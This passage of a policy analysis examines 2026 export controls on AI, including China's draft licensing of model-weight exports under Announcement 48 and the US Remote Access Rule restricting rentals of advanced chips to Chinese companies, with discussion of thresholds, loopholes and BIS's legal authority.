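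The article is less convincing on the economics. Ball had argued that open weights would destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market replies that he can't also claim that the frontier remains valuable, since customers would keep paying for a valuable frontier. But a lead can be valuable and still too short to repay its cost. If customers pay a high price for a new model but switch to a free one after six months, the developer has only those six months to recover the whole cost of training.

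#### What the proposed measures could do

In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A listing would make it harder for a company to buy chips for its next model, but it would not stop Americans from downloading its existing one, because the list restricts only what the company receives.

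Financial sanctions could go further by stopping Americans from paying the company for services. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away weights to sell the technology around them, much as Huawei did with telecom networks. If so, sanctions would threaten the part of the business that earns money. They would have little effect on sales outside the United States, which the Chinese companies also want, or on copies already in circulation.

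Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, while officials were still discussing what to do. Sharma reports that Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", and that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models. Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce their risks. Such requirements are easier to enforce against a company that offers a model to the public than against someone who runs a copy privately.

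The American proposals shared a weakness, since they would take effect only after the weights were public. Only the Chinese government could readily stop a Chinese model from being published, and by late July officials in Beijing were reportedly considering whether to do so.

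## October 2026: China proposes to license exports of model weights

By July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The talks covered closed-weight models and some open-weight ones, including unreleased models, according to a Reuters report relayed in 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*. Officials also considered treating the leak or theft of core AI technology as an offence under national security law.

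On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a narrower proposal, Announcement 48, which would require a licence before a company sends the weights of a leading Chinese model abroad. Foreign customers could still use the model online without a licence, and developers could still publish their weights under a licence that the government promises to grant automatically. The Commerce Ministry said it had consulted the main companies beforehand. Their interest in foreign customers may explain why the proposal left out the broader limits on access, though the ministry did not say which of their suggestions it had accepted.

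### The catalogue and the TikTok dispute

The new entries would join the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the two ministries have revised several times since 2001. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence for a restricted one. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that a company can export any other technology freely but has to register the contract.

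The ministries made their best-known change in August 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold its American business. According to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, the ministries restricted interactive AI interfaces and AI systems that use data analysis to choose content for each user. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is one of these systems, so ByteDance would probably have needed Beijing's permission to include it in a sale. The new entries applied to every Chinese company, but they gave the Chinese government a say in a sale that the American government was trying to force.

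The ministries kept both entries when they reissued the whole list in 商务部、科技部's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023). In July 2025 they added methods of making lithium-ion batteries. The introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a research center at Georgetown University, takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those methods. ChinaTalk (2026) goes further and describes the recent catalogue as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

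### A draft, and a registration duty already in force

Announcement 48 proposes to add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. They had apparently not issued a final catalogue by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

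A separate duty to register exports took effect on 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue does. A company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies in one of these ways:

- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example.
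- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
- It exports the technology in some other way that the Commerce Ministry has specified in a notice.

The registration duty includes exports that a company has begun but not completed, so a developer that signed a licensing deal in September and still has weights to deliver must register. The company reports the technology's sender and recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value, according to *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通.

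Registration isn't a licence, and companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with this kind of interim duty, and thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license. That is a good reason to begin with registration, but the quality of the data will depend on the companies' judgement. In late November, lawyers were still warning that neither the list of technologies nor the list of activities was settled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

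#### DeepSeek and MiniMax

The first reported registrations came within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relayed the statement without naming the models or the foreign customers.

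State media had an interest in reassuring the industry, and the treatment of two well-known companies is weak evidence of how officials would treat a small one. The report is useful mainly because it suggests that companies were registering open-source releases. None of the listed triggers clearly covers a developer that posts weights for anyone to download. But ChinaTalk had noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and suggested that this might refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a company group.

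#### The Manus case

The change-of-owner trigger has a recent precedent. In December 2025 the American company Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and made AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by using other software). The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and then China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, led a security review that ended with the deal's reversal.

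ChinaTalk says the new trigger "effectively codifies" that case. The ministries probably intend the final catalogue to require an export licence for a similar sale, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad, but the wording may not go quite that far. It refers to technology in China whose owner or controller becomes foreign. If a start-up had already moved its code, staff and ownership to Singapore, its lawyers could argue that the later sale involved no technology in China. The control would then have to apply to the original move, which might happen before the technology was advanced enough to be on the list.

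### Which models would need a licence

The draft's entry for large models would restrict weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, model designs, and methods for training models efficiently or running them faster. A company could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner, even if it kept the weights. The American control on models in the AI Diffusion Rule was narrower and applied only to weights.

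The technology is covered if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Diffusion Rule.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities are at a "global leading" level, meaning in the world's top ten.

#### Is training on "important data" a further condition?

News reports and legal analyses differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data" to need a licence. China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), treats training on such data as a condition. On that reading, a two-trillion-parameter model trained without it would need no licence.

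Bloomberg appears to have merged two items in the Chinese draft, and large models would need a licence whatever data they were trained on. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who work from the draft's text, describe models trained on important data as a separate item with its own exceptions. They add that a model that qualifies for one of those exceptions can still be covered because of its size or ranking. ChinaTalk's account, also based on the draft, gives the three tests without any condition about data.

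The data entry can cover models too small or too weak to meet the other tests. The draft would ban exports of models that companies offer as a service after training them on "core data", the most sensitive official category. It would restrict those trained on "important data" unless the data was lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training material. A developer using the 0.1 percent exception would also have to show that it had taken security precautions, that the model would not reproduce the data, and that the data had not substantially improved the model's ability to do core research in the field concerned.

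If the ministries count in tokens, even 0.1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3 would be 14.8 billion tokens, or roughly 150,000 books. A few pages about a weapon or a power grid could do more harm than all the rest, so the extra conditions protect against misuse much better than the percentage does.

#### The tests applied to Chinese models

ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. ChinaTalk attributes this to China's shortage of computing power.

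Chinese developers' model designs also keep the number down. Many of their models, like DeepSeek's V3, use only some of their parameters for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per token for each active parameter, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about twelve times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about seven trillion tokens would be enough.

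The parameter test covers some models that the operations test does not. ChinaTalk lists four models that meet the parameter test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 from the search company Baidu, and two Alibaba models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan had no models above two trillion parameters, but all had models near or above one trillion. ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed two trillion. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. The test could soon cover most leading Chinese models unless the ministries raise the threshold.

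Developers can also easily adjust a model's parameter count. A developer that wanted to avoid licensing could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and use the saved computing power to train the model for longer, which might even produce a better model. A badly trained model with 2.1 trillion parameters would need a licence even if nobody had much reason to want it.

The ranking test could apply to the developer that stopped at 1.9 trillion. It refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad. A model can qualify through its general performance, its skill at a particular task, its worldwide use, its safety or its training efficiency. Kimi K3 led a major coding leaderboard in July, so it would probably also have met this test then. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models are below the other two thresholds, so whether the rules cover them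 depends on which rankings the ministries accept, and the draft doesn't name any.

This uncertainty is the test's main weakness. Rating organisations use different methods and often disagree. A cheap and popular model could qualify through heavy use even if dozens of others were more capable. A developer might need a licence because its model was unusually safe, which is an odd reason to restrict exports. A model's rank also depends on its competitors, so a model that needed no licence when a company agreed to supply its weights might enter the top ten and need one before delivery.

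Ranking has the advantage of moving with the frontier, like the Diffusion Rule's exemption for any closed model weaker than the best open one. But if a closed Chinese model ranked eighth in the world and an open-weight model ranked third, the closed model's developer would still need a licence under the Chinese draft, while the American rule would have exempted the model.

The tests determine which models need a licence, and the licensing authority then decides whether to allow a particular transfer. None of the tests limits how many copies a company may send. This approach suits weights because the recipient gains almost everything from the first copy.

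### What counts as an export

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the questions and answers that the Commerce Ministry published with the announcement. The ministry said the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The table applies the ministry's answers to a model covered by the large-model entry.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
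|---|---|
| They use it through an API, a website or an app | No export of the model |
| They run a lightweight version on their own devices | No export of the model |
| The developer runs it in its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| The developer gives a foreign customer a copy of the weights | Export that needs a licence |
| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence promised |
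| Someone passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry would leave online use unrestricted, distinguishing between using a model and receiving a copy, as BIS did for cloud software in 2014. The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not made that distinction. The Chinese proposal is easier for developers to follow than that order was, but it does little to restrict distillation.

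The ministry's answer about online use covers restricted models but does not mention prohibited ones, such as those trained on core data. A developer of a prohibited model therefore has no assurance that it would be allowed to serve foreign customers, even from a data center in Beijing.

Lightweight versions are less clearly defined. The ministry probably had in mind a small model for a phone, made by distilling a large one. But a compressed version of a two-trillion-parameter model might run on a customer's own servers and keep most of the original's abilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the label, because the ministry has not said how much smaller or weaker a lightweight version has to be.

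#### Data centers abroad

A company that copies its own model to its own servers in Singapore counts as exporting it, even if no other company ever holds the weights. The ministry considers the risk "relatively controllable" and offers an automatic licence. It promises the same for technology sent to computing centers that Chinese companies build and operate abroad, for chip manufacturing in foreign factories, for joint research using foreign resources and for work on international standards. It said companies in these cases could in effect export as soon as they filed.

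The ministry's examples do not include rented computing power. A Chinese developer that trains in a Malaysian-owned data center has to send its code there, and perhaps a partly trained model. If what it sends meets one of the tests, the transfer appears to be an export to a site the developer neither owns nor operates. The ministry gave its examples as illustrations, so rented sites may also qualify, but a developer could not be sure of that.

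If the developer finishes training at such a data center in Malaysia and sends the model straight to a customer in France, the finished weights have never been in China. They seem to fall outside the control under the ministry's own test, although the code sent to Malaysia would not. The Diffusion Rule had covered weights trained anywhere on American chips. The published Chinese explanations describe no such reach, even though Chinese companies do much of their computing abroad. American rules may also apply to the data center.

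#### Open-source releases

The draft does not cover weights that are already public, so anyone could keep sharing Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July. But Moonshot would need a licence to sell its unpublished training code abroad, because K3 passes the parameter test.

The Chinese draft would treat publishing new model weights as an export that requires an automatic licence, whereas American export regulations don't cover published software. Developers might notice little difference at first, but the government would learn about each release in advance and could stop it by withholding the licence.

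How automatic the licences will be therefore matters more than the thresholds. Akin notes that the government has not released all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to treat the promised arrangements as exemptions already in force. The ministry excluded papers that have already been published, but it did not explain whether researchers need permission before they publish a new paper about a restricted training method.

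The difference in treatment between old and new releases gives developers a reason to publish early. ChinaTalk points out that a company could keep a model above the thresholds outside the licensing system by publishing it before the final catalogue takes effect. The company would still have to register the release if the interim duty covers publication, as the reports about DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest.

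### Safety, intellectual property and leverage

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as its main reason. It says criminals or other hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack power grids, defence companies and government networks, and that China wants AI to remain under human control. Several entries in the draft fit this reason well. It would ban exports of certain systems that write malicious code and disguise it from antivirus software, and would restrict advanced tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The July talks also suggest the worry is genuine. Reuters' sources said officials were concerned that Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws and that the United States might use it against China.

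Safety explains the large-model entry less well. If licences for open-source releases are automatic, a criminal group could download a powerful model as soon as its developer published it. A Malaysian bank is much less dangerous, but if it wanted a private copy of an unpublished model, it would have to wait while the developer applied for a licence. The ministry could reply that filing lets officials stop a dangerous release. That is true only if they are willing to refuse licences, in which case developers cannot treat approval as automatic.

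ChinaTalk reads the entries on large models, chip design, memory chips and computing clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, which fits the details better. Chinese developers usually publish their weights but keep their training data and code private, and the draft would restrict the code. It would not restrict API access, which earns money without revealing how the model works. The draft would also cover design technology for AI chips made with 14-nanometer or more advanced processes, which is valuable to competitors but of little use to criminals. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who want to prevent an "outflow of core technologies".

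Chinese leaders may not see protecting commercial secrets and protecting national security as separate motives. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

Other observers see the draft as a bargaining tool. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, presents it as retaliation for American limits on chips. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance" and a signal that better relations with the West would not make China stand still. This view is plausible because the 2020 change to the catalogue came during a dispute with Washington.

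The Commerce Ministry denies aiming at any country and calls the revision routine. Announcement 48 is not formally a reciprocal measure. Akin explains that the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade, which are separate from the dual-use controls. The power to reciprocate comes from the Export Control Law, which allows the government to act against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security or interests. However, the 2023 catalogue provides that technologies with both civil and military uses come under export-control law. If the government later classified a model as dual-use, it could use the power to reciprocate, along with a broader definition of export that includes supplying controlled items to foreigners.

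The ministry promised extra help with technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. This resembles a reciprocity condition, because a country might join to get better access to Chinese models. But the ministry did not say what members would have to do in return, or whether they would have to control the technology after receiving it.

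Model weights give China much less leverage than rare earths. A carmaker that loses its supply of magnets may have to stop production, while a company that cannot get the newest Chinese weights can keep using the previous version, call the new one through its API or buy access to an American model. The threat would matter more to universities and governments that need to run a model on their own computers and cannot afford to train one. They would still have every model Chinese developers had already published, so they would fall behind gradually and have time to look for another supplier.

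## November 2026: the United States licenses remote access to computing power

Since 19 November 2026, the Remote Access Rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips if a large amount of their computing power will go to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips never enter such a country. A Malaysian-owned data center may therefore need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese developer that trains models there. Under China's draft, the developer might also need Beijing's permission to send its code to the data center. BIS issued the Remote Access Rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had considered public comments.

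The rule calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in a footnote that it took the term from an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are the AI chips that BIS already controlled.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company could still get the computing power of chips it could not lawfully buy. It could rent time on chips in someone else's data center, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own chips and have a factory outside China make them. BIS tightened the law on all three, but the control on renting departs furthest from its earlier practice.

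### Which rentals need a licence

The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to exports and reexports of AI chips and to transfers within a foreign country. A company needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data center where more than 12 million aggregate TPP is, or will be, available "to or for" companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The control also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology.

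The licence requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country. A seller in California can ship H100s to most data centers in Japan without a licence, but it needs one if the data center rents a thousand of its chips to a Chinese AI company. No licence exceptions are available. BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes it will refuse a licence when a Chinese company wants to own the newest chips. Treating rentals less strictly makes some sense, since a provider can still cut off a customer.

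The words "to or for" extend the control beyond Chinese tenants. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says in its explanation of the rule that the words cover a customer from another country that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. A Singaporean firm that rents 5,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese bank would therefore be covered.

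The meaning of "providing" a model is less clear. If it means handing over the weights, the rule restricts one way of passing a trained model to a Chinese company. If it includes API access, a developer that runs its model in a foreign data center might trigger a licence requirement by selling subscriptions to Chinese companies. BIS had mostly not restricted API access, apart from the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, so the broader reading would make a large policy change through a single word.

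### Checking the customer's customers

As elsewhere in the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Under a note to section 744.24, a chip seller should find out how the data center checks its own customers and be able to give BIS that information. If the data center refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

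The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control of the data center's customers. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", National Law Review reports. The checks are broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a start-up moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but its main shareholder still lives in Beijing, the checks should reveal that a person in China controls it.

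Law firms differ on whether the start-up would then be covered. Holland & Knight says the note appears to expand "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the covered customers include those owned or controlled by people or companies in D:5 countries. A cautious provider would treat the start-up as Chinese and might turn away some companies that BIS would have let it serve.

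### When a data center changes its tenants

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which needs its own license. Otherwise, a data center could pass the check at the time of sale and take on Chinese customers a month later. Whoever has the chips must get the license, including a company that had no part in importing them.

Suppose a Japanese operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 to rent to Japanese customers. In January 2027, a customer renting 1,000 of the chips leaves, and a Chinese developer offers to rent them instead. The chips would not move or change owner, but the operator would need a licence from BIS before accepting.

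A company that ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers, according to National Law Review. The usual exemption for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content is not available to anyone who knows that equipment containing the chips is going to a restricted data center.

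#### Ninety days for existing providers

Some data centers were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. Those that want to continue must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline because BIS was slow to decide.

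WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. A data center that continues an existing rental has not exported anything since November or changed how it uses its chips. The only stated consequence of refusing to apply for a licence concerns future chip supply. That is a serious threat to a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it needs.

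If chips were already on their way when the rule took effect, sellers had 30 days to complete the shipment under the previous rules.

#### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products or a social media company uses to choose videos. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and it cannot generate new content. A company that relies on this exception must report the arrangement to BIS.

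This lets Chinese shopping and video apps keep renting chips near their foreign users. BIS says such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable if the danger is a model that can help design weapons. But BIS also wants to prevent "weaponized disinformation", and a recommender system can determine which political videos millions of people see.

The word "exclusively" will be hard to apply. A shop that also used its rented chips to write product descriptions would lose the exception. A customer could use the chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the data center's operator might not notice.

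### What 12 million TPP allows

Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the peak speed of about 758 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, chips with that total speed would complete, in the 7.776 million seconds of a 90-day rental,

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At that rate, a customer would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The table shows what a Chinese company could do with rented chips just below the threshold.

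| Task | Operations | Time at 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model, using 1 percent of a 10²⁶ training run | 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| Match the largest Chinese training runs as of October 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| Reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

The threshold is therefore low enough to keep a single rental from producing a leading model in a useful time, but a company could still adapt someone else's leading model, which it could download if the weights were open.

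WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, which is more than twice as high. But the allowance covered everything a company bought, while the new threshold covers only the computing power that a data center provides to or for D:5 companies. A Malaysian operator with 20,000 H100s would far exceed the old allowance, but it would be below the new threshold if it rented only 500 of them to Chinese companies.

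It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300 chips are enough. Nvidia sells the B300 in cabinets of 72, so four cabinets would suffice. In May 2025, BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server uses at most about 10 kilowatts, so 758 H100s need about one megawatt, and a restricted rental can take up a small part of a large data center.

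### What the threshold misses

#### Customers and sites

The threshold appears to apply to all the D:5 companies at a data center together. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that covered companies receive at one site or across linked sites. On that reading, a data center that rented 80 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies would need a licence, because the total is 800. BIS's introduction refers to "an entity" in the singular, which could mean that each company is counted separately, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that interpretation.

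A single developer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers, for a total of 7,000, without any of the ten exceeding the threshold. BIS anticipated part of this problem by counting "linked data centers" as one. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) describes these as sites whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The links can be digital or physical, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one cluster over three buildings.

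But the ten unrelated operators have no such network. If the developer joined their chips into a single training run, it would arguably have linked them itself, though the operators might not know. Slow connections make such a run difficult, but they hardly matter for answering questions with a finished model. Even 757 H100s have enough memory for 58 copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

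The rule therefore treats ten small customers as one large one, and a large customer can appear small by splitting its rentals among providers. To correct this, BIS would have to add up each customer's rentals across all providers. Each data center has only its own records, so providers in many countries would have to report to BIS or to one another.

#### Time

The threshold also does not depend on how long a rental lasts. A Chinese company needs a licence to rent 2,000 H100s for a week, which is enough to complete about 4.8 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent utilisation. It could complete nearly twenty times as many by renting 757 H100s for a year, which does not need a licence.

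A limit on speed is easier to apply than a limit on chip-hours, because a seller has to decide before shipping and cannot predict how many hours a tenant will use. But the data center could measure the total hours from its bills, so BIS could add a limit on chip-hours for licenses and for rentals that last months.

#### Data centers in the United States

Chips in an American data center have not left the country, so the new control does not cover them. A Chinese developer that cannot rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia could apparently rent them in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24.

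This seemingly backwards result arises because the rule still regulates the export or transfer of chips. There is also a security argument for preferring Virginia, since American officials can serve a court order on a provider there and inspect the building without asking another government. They would still have to know which rentals to look at, and the 2024 draft that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs never became law.

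### A licence for five countries

To curb smuggling, BIS added a destination control for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which it considers more likely than most countries to be sources of diverted chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This control has no minimum quantity. The Diffusion Rule would have let a Malaysian university import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but that exception is gone. The university now generally needs a licence for a single eight-chip server, even if its only users are Malaysian students. The Diffusion Rule had treated Poland like Malaysia, but a Polish university needs no licence for the same server.

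BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. It considers the risk to American security, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. BIS does not give the countries allocations, so one that improves its inspections may get more licences but has no set amount on which to base plans for a data center.

BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It could add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The Diffusion Rule had offered governments a larger quota for cooperating, whereas the new rule relies more on the threat of penalties. Both methods depend on knowing whether a government is failing to prevent evasion or is unaware of it.

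#### The exemption for American companies

A buyer in the five countries doesn't need this licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month's sales to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

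BIS would learn from these reports where the chips went, but not who was renting them. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence under section 744.24 to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. WilmerHale notes that the data-center control has no exception for American operators.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Amazon could receive chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur while a Malaysian competitor waited for a licence to buy the same chips. BIS can defend this on security grounds, because it has more power over a company that does most of its business in the United States. But the exemption also fits the Diffusion Rule's commercial aim of keeping the world's AI on American-run infrastructure.

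#### The provision on the UAE

Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain approved parties. They describe it as new, but it probably continues BIS's July arrangement. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* says the July rule "maintains" a licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions, and BIS's summary of the November rule names only the other five countries as newly controlled.

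BIS had a technical reason to keep a separate provision for the UAE. Exports of these chips to countries in Country Group D:4 need a licence, but BIS moved the UAE out of that group in July. In November it also repealed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Without the separate provision, exports of these chips to the UAE might no longer have been subject to any destination-based control.

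### Chips made in foreign factories

BIS also restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign factories. It already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled data-center chips unless the factory could show otherwise. The new rule removes two ways to show this for chips whose designer or designer's parent company is in China, another country of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries. For these chips, the factory can generally overcome the presumption only if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets the conditions to count as "authorized".

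Without this change, a Chinese company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips could have ordered its own design from a factory abroad, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore. The change also burdens designers with no connection to China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized designers and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

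### The end of the control on weights

The November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed entry 4E091, the only entry on its control list for model weights, and the companion rule that covered weights trained abroad on American chips. It also removed the country quotas, the exception for small orders and the special status for approved data-center companies. BIS kept its claim of jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and section 744.24 depends on that claim.

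This protects exporters from a later administration enforcing the Diffusion Rule against new sales. It also makes the gap in controls on model weights permanent unless BIS writes a new control. An American company that trained a closed model in Texas could apparently sell a copy to a civilian company in Shanghai without a licence for the weights, although the controls on weapons and military intelligence would still apply.

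Yet a Japanese data center might need a licence to host the training if the developer planned to provide the model to the same Shanghai company. The customer could copy and keep the finished weights, but the American rule would restrict only the computing power, which is used up. Commercial developers have little wish to sell their weights, as BIS could point out, but that was equally true when it adopted the control.

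### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act covers transfers of "items", and BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that the new rule materially narrows this position without entirely overturning it. The rule would generally still not cover a foreign customer who rents ordinary computers, or a Chinese company that uses 100 H100s in a large data center.

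WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to claim more power than before, because the rule affects a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The firm doubts that the act supports every part of the rule. BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

The House of Representatives passed that bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to items subject to the EAR. BIS could then also regulate rentals from data centers in Virginia. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

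BIS may have asked for new powers to avoid a lawsuit or to cover chips inside the United States, so the request does not prove that it lacked power over rentals abroad. Still, the bill is awkward for BIS. WilmerHale quotes a congressional description of it as an expansion of the government's authority to restrict adversaries' remote access to AI chips, and much of that expansion would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority over rentals abroad.

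BIS's authority looks stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. When a company ships new chips to a data center in Japan, it exports an item, and BIS has long required licences based on how the buyer will use an item. Considering whom the data center will serve is a natural use of that power.

BIS's position is weaker when the chips are already in Japan and only the tenant changes. BIS has to call this a transfer of the chips, although they stay in the same racks under the same owner. Its regulations treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. But if every new tenant can count as a change of end use, BIS comes close to regulating the service it said was outside its authority.

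The 90-day demand on existing providers is the hardest part to justify, because they may not have exported any chips or changed how they use them. BIS might reply that it is only deciding whether to let them buy more chips, not punishing them for the old rental. But a licensing agency can consider a buyer's conduct without requiring a separate licence for a service.

### The claim that some rentals were already illegal

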